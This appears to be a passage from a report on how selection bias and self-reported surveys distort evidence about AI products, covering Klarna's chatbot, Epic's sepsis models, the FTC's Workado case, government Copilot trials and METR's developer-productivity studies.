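Most of Enke's participants could do the necessary arithmetic. When asked directly for the average of ten drawn numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% answered correctly. Participants apparently never thought about the hidden numbers. In another version of the task, the computer chose at random which numbers to hide, so participants only had to count each hidden number as 100, but many still averaged only the numbers they could see.

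Enke then added a one-line hint, on the screen and in the instructions, to pay attention to the numbers not shown. On a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 means ignoring the hidden numbers completely, average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30 and median neglect from 0.50 to 0.10. Making the sums easier also reduced neglect, even though it didn't make what was missing easier to work out. Easier sums may have left participants more attention for the hidden numbers.

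In the dice game, Barron and colleagues tried leading questions meant to make people notice the problem, and a second table that drew attention to the projects missing from the record. Neither reduced the error, but using two dice instead of three did. On a scale where 0 means relying fully on the record and 1 means choosing correctly, the average rose from −0.09 to 0.27, which is still much closer to full reliance.

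The most likely reason for the difference is that the dice game required a harder calculation once people remembered the missing cases. Enke's participants only had to add a 70 or a 130 for each hidden number, while participants in the dice game had to work out a conditional probability, which few people can do in their heads. Readers of case studies face an even harder problem because nobody has told them the selection rule. If this explanation is right, a note on a vendor's website that the company also ran nine other pilots might change few minds unless it gave their results.

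*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory that buyers treat a seller's silence as bad news. In the laboratory game, one player had private information and could disclose it or stay silent, and the other had to judge what silence meant. The informed players disclosed good information and withheld bad information. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had received repeated feedback. Players who withheld bad information were mostly right about how the others would react, so they benefited from staying silent and some information remained undisclosed.

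An earlier version of the paper, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), reported that people interpreted silence more accurately after learning how often players disclosed at each level of quality. That information leaves people with much less to calculate, which may be why it helped when the extra table in the dice game did not. The finding deserves less weight because the 2021 abstract does not repeat it.

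Feedback did not help in Enke's experiment, where participants completed six practice tasks and learned the right answer each time. Six tasks may be too few to learn from, since the true average in each one also depends on luck. A hospital that buys a major system every few years gets even less feedback, and it seldom learns what happened in unpublished pilots.

### From the laboratory to the purchasing committee

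None of these experiments used AI products, and the participants had no professional stake in the answers. The available evidence suggests that experts make the same error, however. Barron and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Koehler and Mercer of investment companies that advertised only their best-performing funds, which neither expert nor novice investors allowed for. Lifchits and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that prompting people to think about what an advertisement leaves out can reduce the error.

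Higher stakes may make buyers more careful, but the experiments give only weak reason to expect them to be careful enough to correct for selection. Enke's participants could earn up to €18 for an accurate estimate, and the selection problem reduced their expected earnings from €10.32 to €6.33. Those who spent longer on a task did only slightly better.

Professional buyers, unlike the participants, can look for the missing cases. A hospital can ask a vendor for a list of every pilot, call a site that stopped, or run its own trial. But it has less information than the participants did about how the cases were selected. In the Berlin laboratory, people who did not know how the dice determined success relied even more on the selected record and invested more often than those who knew.

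Selection neglect is therefore likely to affect AI buyers too, but these experiments don't measure how much. The 55-point swing was in bets about unnamed founders, so it can't be used to estimate the share of software purchases that success stories decide. Purchasing decisions usually involve several people, but this may reduce the bias less than expected if they have all read the same case studies. In an earlier series of experiments, Enke showed participants the estimates of two others who had received the same selected numbers, and most participants kept their original answers.

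## Vendor testimonials checked against later evidence

Buyers can sometimes check a vendor's claims against later evidence, such as an outside test, a company's accounts or a regulator's complaint. These checks help distinguish false claims from claims that were true but incomplete.

### How companies produce a customer story

A vendor's marketing staff usually ask the sales team for a satisfied customer with impressive figures. They interview a manager at that company, often the one who chose the product, and draft the testimonial. The customer's managers, lawyers and press office then approve it. The customer supplies the figures, either company can remove anything it dislikes, and nobody else has to check the result. Vendors also quote results that customers publish themselves, as Microsoft did with a British government trial of its Copilot assistant.

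The customer may have its own reasons to look good. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's models in February 2024. Fortune (2024), reporting the results from Klarna's press release, noted that the company was approaching profitability after steep losses and was reportedly preparing to go public. Savings from AI would appeal to potential investors.

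OpenAI's customer story *Klarna* gives figures from the assistant's first month and quotes only Klarna's chief executive and a senior engineering director.

| Published figure | What a reader would still need to know |
|---|---|
| 2.3 million chats, two-thirds of the total | How many ended without an answer or went on to a person |
| The work of 700 full-time agents | How Klarna converted chats into staff |
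| Customer satisfaction on a par with human agents | Who answered the survey, and whether people and AI got equally hard questions |
| 25% fewer repeat inquiries | How many answers were wrong, including those to customers who gave up |
| Under 2 minutes per errand, down from 11 | When Klarna measured the 11 minutes, and for which questions |
| $40 million more profit in 2024 | The actual result, since this was a forecast |

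These gaps do not mean that the figures were too favourable, and the estimate of 700 agents may even be cautious. If each of the 2.3 million chats had taken one agent 11 minutes, they would have filled about 420,000 hours, a month's work for some 2,600 people. Klarna presumably allowed for agents who handle several chats at once.

The satisfaction scores are harder to interpret. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told the trade publication CX Dive that many of the questions Klarna receives are simple and repetitive, which suits automation, while people get the more complicated ones. Suppose human agents would satisfy 90% of customers with easy questions and 80% of those with hard ones. An assistant that handled only easy questions and satisfied 80% of customers would score the same as human agents who handled only hard ones, even though those agents would have satisfied 90% of the assistant's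 customers.

In June 2026 OpenAI's page on Klarna still carried the 2024 figures and gave no date for a later check. Nobody seems to have counted how many AI customer stories give a baseline, a comparison group, an error rate or the date of the last check, so it is unclear how typical Klarna's story is.

### Klarna after the first month

Klarna's forecast of $40 million for 2024 was close, at least by the company's own accounts. The Information reported that Klarna, in its filing for a stock market listing, put the assistant's savings that year at $39 million. The same article called the savings Klarna attributed to AI "pitifully small" for a company that had promoted them so loudly.

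It is less clear how much of the saving came from the assistant. According to Fintech Takes, a newsletter on financial technology, Klarna's customer service and operations costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. That is a drop of 16% in the year before the launch and 15% in the launch year. A reader who saw only the 2023 and 2024 costs might credit the assistant with the whole $37 million drop. Costs might have stopped falling without it, but nobody can tell from an account that omits the earlier trend.

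In May 2025 Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. CX Dive reported that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had told Bloomberg that the company focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality". Many headlines then called the AI project a failure. Siemiatkowski replied that the headlines were wrong and that Klarna was giving AI more customer service work, according to OODA Loop's news summary *Klarna CEO*.

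A Klarna spokesperson also told CX Dive that the assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries, that response times had improved by 82% and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. These may not have been new measurements. All three match the first month's figures, which included a fall from 11 minutes to 2, or 82%.

By November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, and maintained that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. Leggett disagreed, citing complaints about generic answers, and called Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". CX Dive also reported that customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. But Klarna had 32% more active users by then, so the cost per user fell by about 10%.

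In a podcast interview that CX Dive summarised, Siemiatkowski said the assistant now answers easy questions, while people, some of them recruited from Klarna's own customers, provide a "VIP experience". He also said that nobody had lost a job when the assistant arrived, because the agents it replaced worked for outside contractors, which moved them to other work. CX Dive had earlier reported that Klarna laid off workers.

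None of these accounts includes an error rate, so they do not establish how often the assistant gave wrong answers, in 2024 or later. The first-month figures may all have been true, but they did not measure how well Klarna served customers who needed a person, which it later tried to fix.

### Workado's 98% accuracy

Klarna's claims are hard to disprove because the company never explained how to test them. Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, made a claim that outsiders could test. According to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, Workado advertised that its tool was more than 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude.

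In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law on misleading advertising, alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose content. Tossing a coin to decide whether each text came from AI would have scored about 50%.

The FTC also alleged that Workado had trained the tool to classify only academic writing, although the company told customers that it had also trained it on blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The tool may well have done better on academic texts, in which case the 98% figure could have been a fair guide for a university but a very poor one for a magazine.

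Workado settled, so no court weighed the 53% figure against whatever evidence the company had. Law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's note *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the final order to 28 August 2025. According to the FTC, the order forbids Workado to make claims about how well its detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement.

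The order binds only one company, and the standard behind it is still unsettled. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, expects in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that competent evidence for AI claims will have to include information about how the company trained and tested the model. Regulators will probably find it easier to act against a false percentage than against a true story about an unusually successful customer.

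### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells electronic records software to many US hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses a patient's records to estimate their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Studies of such tools usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect tool and 0.5 for random guessing.

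Epic told customers that its tool had scored between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021. That year, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent external validation, meaning a test by people other than the developer, on data the developer did not choose.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) applied the tool to the records of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. The tool missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) despite raising alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of the stays with an alert (about 12%) involved sepsis.

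Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from a difference in definitions. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A tool tested this way can score well by recognising cases that doctors already suspect. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients, but he did not think its analysis was wrong. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study, which found that the tool could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before they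 received treatment.

The tool also did worse in hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments in Houston, with a median advance warning of zero minutes.

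### Epic's replies

Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had used a hypothetical set-up, without the tuning a hospital should do first, and had set the alert threshold low, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But Michigan's hospital had adopted that threshold, and it was within the range Epic suggested, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases. The AUROC would have stayed the same because it does not depend on the threshold.

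When a different study found that the tool's alerts came late, Epic made the opposite objection. In *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), a spokesperson said the study's threshold was several points higher than most customers use. Both objections may be reasonable, since raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases. A hospital therefore needs results for the threshold it plans to use.

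Epic and its critics also drew opposite conclusions from the same number. In the Michigan data, the tool flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. Epic said doctors might otherwise have missed these patients, while the researchers stressed that they were only 7% of sepsis cases.

A more useful denominator is the number of sepsis patients whom doctors had not treated promptly. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the patients the tool missed still got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who did not. Adding the 183 the tool flagged gives roughly 870 patients not treated promptly, so it flagged about one in five. Staff would have had to look into 38 flagged stays to find each of those 183 patients.

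Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the tool to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Patient survival matters more than an AUROC, but other changes in care could explain the link, and Epic chose which study to cite. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) documents that independent evidence on patient outcomes is scarce for medical AI generally.

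### A second version that matched its claims

In 2022, Epic released a redesigned sepsis model that hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. Epic had begun the redesign in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared. It reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version at three sites.

That claim held up when Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. They were just below Epic's range in one system, within it in another and above it in the other two. On the same patients, the old version scored 0.65 to 0.84. The result is more convincing because Wong and Singh had both worked on the critical 2021 study.

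Despite the good AUROC, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients later developed sepsis when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases. To find one case that would begin within 12 hours, staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts. Wong and colleagues also had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because those patients met the sepsis criteria within the first hour, before the blood count that the tool needs for a reliable score was available.

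A vendor and a critic could quote very different AUROCs for the tool and both be correct, because the result depends on how its scores are counted. The tool recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.86 when it counted each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when it counted every score separately. When every score was counted, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one.

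Good results for the new version also do not help hospitals that still run the old one. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations had stayed with the original.

### How often vendors' figures hold up

The first sepsis model, Klarna and Workado are well known because something went wrong, or seemed to, so they can't show what share of vendors' claims are false. Journalists and regulators have much more reason to pursue a claim that fails than to report that an advertised figure was about right. A fair estimate would need a list of claims that someone drew up before knowing how they turned out.

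For one vendor, Epic, a systematic review comes fairly close to checking testimonials against later evidence. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) searched for every external validation of Epic's prediction tools published between January 2018 and August 2025. They found 22 eligible studies, covering over 2.3 million patients, and compared the results with Epic's own figures.

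| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUROC | Outside AUROC | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |

All six outside figures were lower than Epic's, but two were lower by only 0.01. The readmission tool's shortfall was also small, and three of its five studies covered unusual groups, such as cancer patients or patients in Switzerland. The other three tools fell short by at least 0.11, enough to change whether a hospital decides to use them.

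These results come from one company and six tools, and outside researchers decided which tools to test. Patel and colleagues warn that studies with poor results may have gone unpublished, which would make the outside figures too high. The figures could instead be too low if researchers mostly test tools they already doubt. The averages also leave out large differences between hospitals. In a study of the first sepsis model at nine hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, below Epic's range at every hospital.

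### What a testimonial can show

A testimonial is good evidence that a named organisation used a tool for a particular task and was satisfied enough to be associated with it. Klarna's testimonial shows that in 2024 a chatbot could take on millions of customer service chats in a month. Nothing since has contradicted that, and Klarna still relied on the assistant for most inquiries more than a year later.

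Because vendors pick customers with good results, the gains in a testimonial also give buyers a rough idea of the best they can expect. If the featured customer saved little, the product is unlikely to save others much. Some buyers may still do better than the vendor's figures, since two of the four health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model got better results than Epic had reported.

A testimonial also names a customer the buyer can call. The buyer can ask what share of answers are wrong, what the tool cannot handle and whether the customer still uses it the same way. A company that had called Klarna in early 2025 might have heard about the fall in quality before the press reported it.

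## Workplace trials of AI assistants: who takes part and who answers

The organiser of a workplace trial knows how many people had the tool, a number that customer stories rarely include. Readers can use it to work out how much the people who never reported back could change the result.

In late 2024 several British government departments tried Microsoft 365 Copilot and evaluated it in different ways. Copilot uses language models to draft documents, summarise meetings and search a user's files from inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs.

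### Twenty-six minutes a day

The best-known result comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), which covered 20,000 staff in 12 public bodies from October to December 2024. Towards the end, the service sent them a survey, and 7,115 answered. Those respondents reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, which would add up to 13 working days a year.

Respondents estimated how much time they saved each day by choosing a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The service took the midpoint of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. Respondents could not report losing time. If the service also used the midpoint for the lowest range, someone who lost half an hour a day correcting Copilot's drafts counted as saving two and a half minutes. The scale could also understate gains, since someone who saved two hours counted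 as saving one.

About 64% of licence holders did not answer. Nobody knows how much time they saved, but a reader can calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values the overall average could take given the missing answers. (The same method works for incomplete counts of incidents.) If the 12,885 people who did not answer saved nothing, the average for all 20,000 is

(7,115 × 26 + 12,885 × 0) / 20,000 ≈ 9 minutes

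If they all saved an hour, it is

(7,115 × 26 + 12,885 × 60) / 20,000 ≈ 48 minutes

The lower bound assumes that nobody lost time. The overall average would be zero only if the people who did not answer had lost about 14 minutes a day each.

Usage records narrow the range. About 80% of licence holders had used Copilot in the previous 30 days, which leaves some 4,000 who had not. Only 2% of respondents, or about 140 people, said they never used it, so most of the 4,000 inactive users did not answer the survey. Counting the roughly 3,900 inactive users who did not answer as saving no time lowers the upper bound to 36 minutes. If everyone else who did not answer saved as much as the respondents, the average is 21 minutes. These figures are rough because the service had usage data for only 14,500 people, and some inactive users may have used Copilot earlier in the trial.

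Of the respondents, 82% used Copilot at least several times a week, and the active users who did not answer probably used it less. If respondents judged their own savings correctly, the average saving for all licence holders is therefore more likely to be between 9 and 21 minutes than above 21.

### Counting wasted work as time lost

The Department for Business and Trade (2025), in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*, also tried to measure lost time. It gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, then asked them all to keep a diary for a week. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. They also noted whether they used the output and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot.

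If someone discarded the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the department counted all the time they spent as a loss. For example, if an official spent half an hour making an image that would have taken two hours by hand, but would never have made it without Copilot, the department recorded a loss of half an hour rather than a saving of an hour and a half.

| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | After counting unused output and extra tasks as losses |
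|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

Multiplying the time saved on each type of task by the number of times people recorded it gives a rough daily total. The 300 people whose diaries the department analysed saved about 56 minutes per working day before the adjustment and 24 minutes after it. The adjusted total is close to the cross-government figure of 26 minutes, but the department warns against comparing its findings with other departments' because their methods differed. The adjusted total may be too low, since a summary of a report that an official would not otherwise have read can be worth the time it took.

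Diaries still depend on people's guesses about how long a task would have taken without Copilot. To check these guesses, the department watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, compared with almost 42 for the others, and their summaries were more accurate. They also made slides faster, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for those made without Copilot. In Excel they were slower and less accurate, although diary-keepers had reported saving time on data analysis. Each comparison had only two or three people per side, so differences in skill could easily explain some of these results.

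The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. Colleagues without Copilot noticed no improvement in the work of those who had it, but the department interviewed only six colleagues without it. Measuring productivity was not a main aim of the study, and the department collected little data on it, so the study does not establish whether Copilot made the department more productive.

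### Volunteers and randomly chosen users

Random allocation lets an evaluator check whether volunteers are unusually enthusiastic. The Department for Business and Trade found no statistically significant difference in satisfaction between volunteers and randomly chosen users, which is some evidence against the worry that only enthusiasts like AI assistants.

The evidence is weak, however, because the department could compare only people who returned a diary. About 35% of volunteers did, but only about 18% of randomly chosen users, for an overall response rate of 32%. The random group returned only about 54 diaries, so the comparison would more often than not miss a gap of ten percentage points in the share who were satisfied. The randomly chosen users who responded may also have been the ones who liked Copilot. The department did not report a similar test for time saved.

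Usage records show that about 30% of the business department's licence holders used Copilot at all on an average working day. In the cross-government survey, 39% of respondents said they used it several times a day. Usage may have differed between departments, but the most likely explanation for the gap is that heavy users were more willing to answer the survey.

Staff members Thomas and Woolgar (2025) summarised the study for a wider audience in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*, a post on the department's blog. They reported that Copilot did not save time on slides, images or scheduling, but left out the response rate and the lack of evidence for higher productivity.

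### A comparison with people who had no licence

*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) added a large comparison group. The department surveyed 1,716 of its 3,549 licence holders, along with 2,535 staff without a licence who were chosen to match the licence holders' grades and business areas. Both groups reported how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. The department then estimated how much less time Copilot users spent on these tasks, after adjusting for differences in age, job, interest in AI and other characteristics.

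Its headline result was a saving of 19 minutes a day. This appears to be an average per task, so it may not be comparable to the 26 minutes in the cross-government survey. The department's estimates for the eight tasks range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching. They average 19 minutes and add up to 155 minutes a day.

A saving of more than two and a half hours a day is hard to believe, and users did not claim that much when the department asked them directly. About 30% said Copilot saved them over an hour a day, 33% said 30 to 60 minutes and 27% said less than 30. The average is about 37 minutes if the top group is counted as 60 minutes and the others at their midpoints. The savings implied by licence holders' answers thus vary widely with the question asked. People probably find it hard to say how many minutes a day they spend checking grammar or scheduling meetings.

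The department also measured how much its volunteers differed from other staff. Licences had gone to people who applied early or were nominated by colleagues. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (very strong association), the association between having a licence and initial interest in Copilot was 0.48, compared with 0.34 for earlier experience of AI and only 0.11 for grade.

Adjusting for these attitudes raised the estimated time saving from 11 minutes to 19, but lowered the estimated gain in job satisfaction from 0.67 to 0.56 points on a seven-point scale. The department suggests that the time saving rose because people who are keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks anyway, which hides part of the benefit when they get Copilot. If so, self-selection had caused the unadjusted results to understate the time saving and overstate the gain in job satisfaction.

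That explanation may be right, but the department asked people about their initial interest only after they had used Copilot for months. Someone who had come to like it may have remembered being keener at the start than they had been. The adjustment would then partly reflect the effect of the tool. A survey before the trial could have avoided this.

### The Australian trial

Australia ran a similar trial in the first half of 2024, with about 5,765 licences in 56 government agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) found that 69% of survey respondents thought Copilot made them faster. Respondents estimated that it saved up to an hour on some tasks, while up to 7% said it added time to an activity. Only a third of participants used it every day.

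Many participants volunteered, and agencies chose others. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix B*, which describes the methods, 73% of those who answered a survey before using Copilot were optimistic about it. Service delivery staff made up about 25% of the public service but only about 5% of survey responses. Responses fell from 1,556 in the first survey to 831 in the last, perhaps because people had tired of evaluations.

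The agency considered 831 responses enough for a margin of error below five percentage points. That margin covers only random sampling error, and the respondents, about 14% of licence holders, were not a random sample. If 69% of them agreed with a statement, the share of all licence holders who agreed could be between 10% and 96%. The true figure is very unlikely to be near either end, but a larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow that range.

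### How Microsoft presented the results

In *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks*, Microsoft described the British savings as equivalent to giving 1,130 people a full year back every year. That is what 20,000 people would save at 13 days each, with about 230 working days in a year. A note at the bottom says that participants estimated their own savings, but wrongly describes the average as covering all 20,000 people. If the saving were 9 to 21 minutes a day instead of 26, the equivalent would be about 400 to 900 people.

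Microsoft's headline may understate the survey result, since 13 working days is more than two and a half working weeks. But Darren Hardman, the head of Microsoft UK, described the 26 minutes as "less time on admin, more time delivering what matters". The Government Digital Service had said it could not identify how people spent the time they saved, although users did report doing more strategic work.

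The same page quotes a work coach "involved in the trial" who used Copilot to help a jobseeker win seven client bookings in a week. Work coaches advise jobseekers in Jobcentres, but the Department for Work and Pensions did not give Jobcentre staff access to Copilot during its trial. The coach may have been using the free version, which all the department's staff received in April 2025, two months before Microsoft published the story. If so, the story may be true, but it is not a result of the trial.

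The Australian government's evaluators wrote that participants perceived improvements, while Puthucode, a Microsoft manager, wrote in *Microsoft 365 Copilot delivers productivity gains with Australian public servants* that Copilot "delivers significant productivity gains". A reader who sees only the company's account would mistake participants' opinions for measurements of their output.

### What developers believed and what the clock showed

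People can answer a survey honestly and still be wrong about how much time they saved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this in early 2025 with 16 software developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

The developers listed real tasks they needed to do, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Almost every task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, logging their time and usually recording their screens, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Random assignment prevented enthusiasts from using AI only on the tasks where it helped most.

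| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers were slower with AI, but after months of using it they still believed it had made them faster. They predicted which tasks would take longest reasonably well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI. A developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and so never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Some said that AI made the work take less effort, which may have made it feel faster, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this contributed to the slowdown.

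The 19% slowdown is now a historical result, because most of the developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models have since replaced both. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown could have been quite small. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that AI might speed up people working on small new projects or in code they did not know well. The developers in the trial knew their own projects so well that an assistant could add little.

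The gap between belief and measurement was 39 percentage points, but subtracting it from the civil servants' savings would make no sense, because writing emails is very different from fixing bugs in a familiar program. The business department's observed tasks also suggest that Copilot did speed up some office work. The programming trial still shows that a large group of experts, and the users themselves, can be wrong even about whether a tool saves time.

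### When developers refused to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that the results had become unreliable because more developers were declining to take part, as they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept that condition.

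Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join the trial said they had left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without AI but two with it. AI would reduce the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

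Selection probably biased the Copilot surveys and METR's trial in opposite directions. In the surveys, enthusiasts were more likely to volunteer and to answer, which probably made the reported benefits too large. In METR's trial, the greatest enthusiasts stayed away or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the measured benefit was probably too small. Some developers also left tasks unfinished after learning that they could not use AI on them, and one finished none of these tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, leaving them out made work without AI look faster than it was.

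METR estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new recruits, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero. METR still thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of what participants said in interviews, but it considers the trial only very weak evidence of how much more.

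METR says the speed-up could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from the trial. It thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but the affected developers probably include the most active users of AI.

METR's timing was also less reliable than in the first trial. Some developers now did something else while an AI agent worked on a task, so they struggled to say how long the task had taken. Others chose different kinds of tasks because they had AI, much as the civil servants made images they would not otherwise have made. In the example, AI saves the developer 18 hours on the tenth task only if that task was worth doing by hand.

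No simple change to the design solves all of this. METR could give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from holding any back, but the tasks would be less like their normal work. It could have each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, which would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more developers might refuse to take part. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay.

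### What METR has reported since

With the trial in difficulty, METR also turned to surveys. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers and researchers, how AI had changed their work (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The survey also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected value to rise less than speed, because people use AI for quick tasks that matter little, such as building a dashboard their project hardly needs.

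The survey has the same weaknesses as the Copilot evaluations. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, although its own staff and their contacts were much more likely to respond. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected for overconfidence. They may also have overcorrected, or had work that suited AI less well.

METR examined seven people who had said on at least two questions that AI made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Survey respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two results do not directly conflict, because the survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, but they give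 some reason for caution about the larger figures for 2026.

Surveys have usually found larger gains from AI than experiments have. Part of the difference may come from timing, since most experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most surveys in 2025 or later, when AI tools were better, so it is hard to tell how much today's users exaggerate.

A third approach uses records of output. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. The calculation doesn't rely on people's own estimates of how much faster they work, but it assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

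## Government showcases, closed pilots and public registers

The organisers of the Copilot trials knew how many people had a licence, but governments seldom publish how many AI projects they have started or how each one ended. They more readily publish showcases, which are collections of deployments chosen as examples to follow. Britain and the United States also keep public registers, which list AI systems because a rule requires it, whether or not the results are good.

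### Two promoted welfare tools that went no further

In November 2024 the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits system, presented three tools as examples of how AI could help its staff. It had designed Aigent to summarise the evidence in claims for a disability benefit, so that staff could write decision letters faster. A-cubed was meant to help Jobcentre advisers quickly find guidance on helping people towards work. Whitemail scanned letters from the public to find vulnerable people who needed help quickly.

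*AI use for welfare system in doubt* (Toth, 2025) reported that the department had dropped Aigent and A-cubed by late January 2025. They were among at least six abandoned prototypes, which also included tools for training staff and improving communications. The news came from The Guardian, which had made freedom of information requests, a legal means of getting documents from British public bodies.

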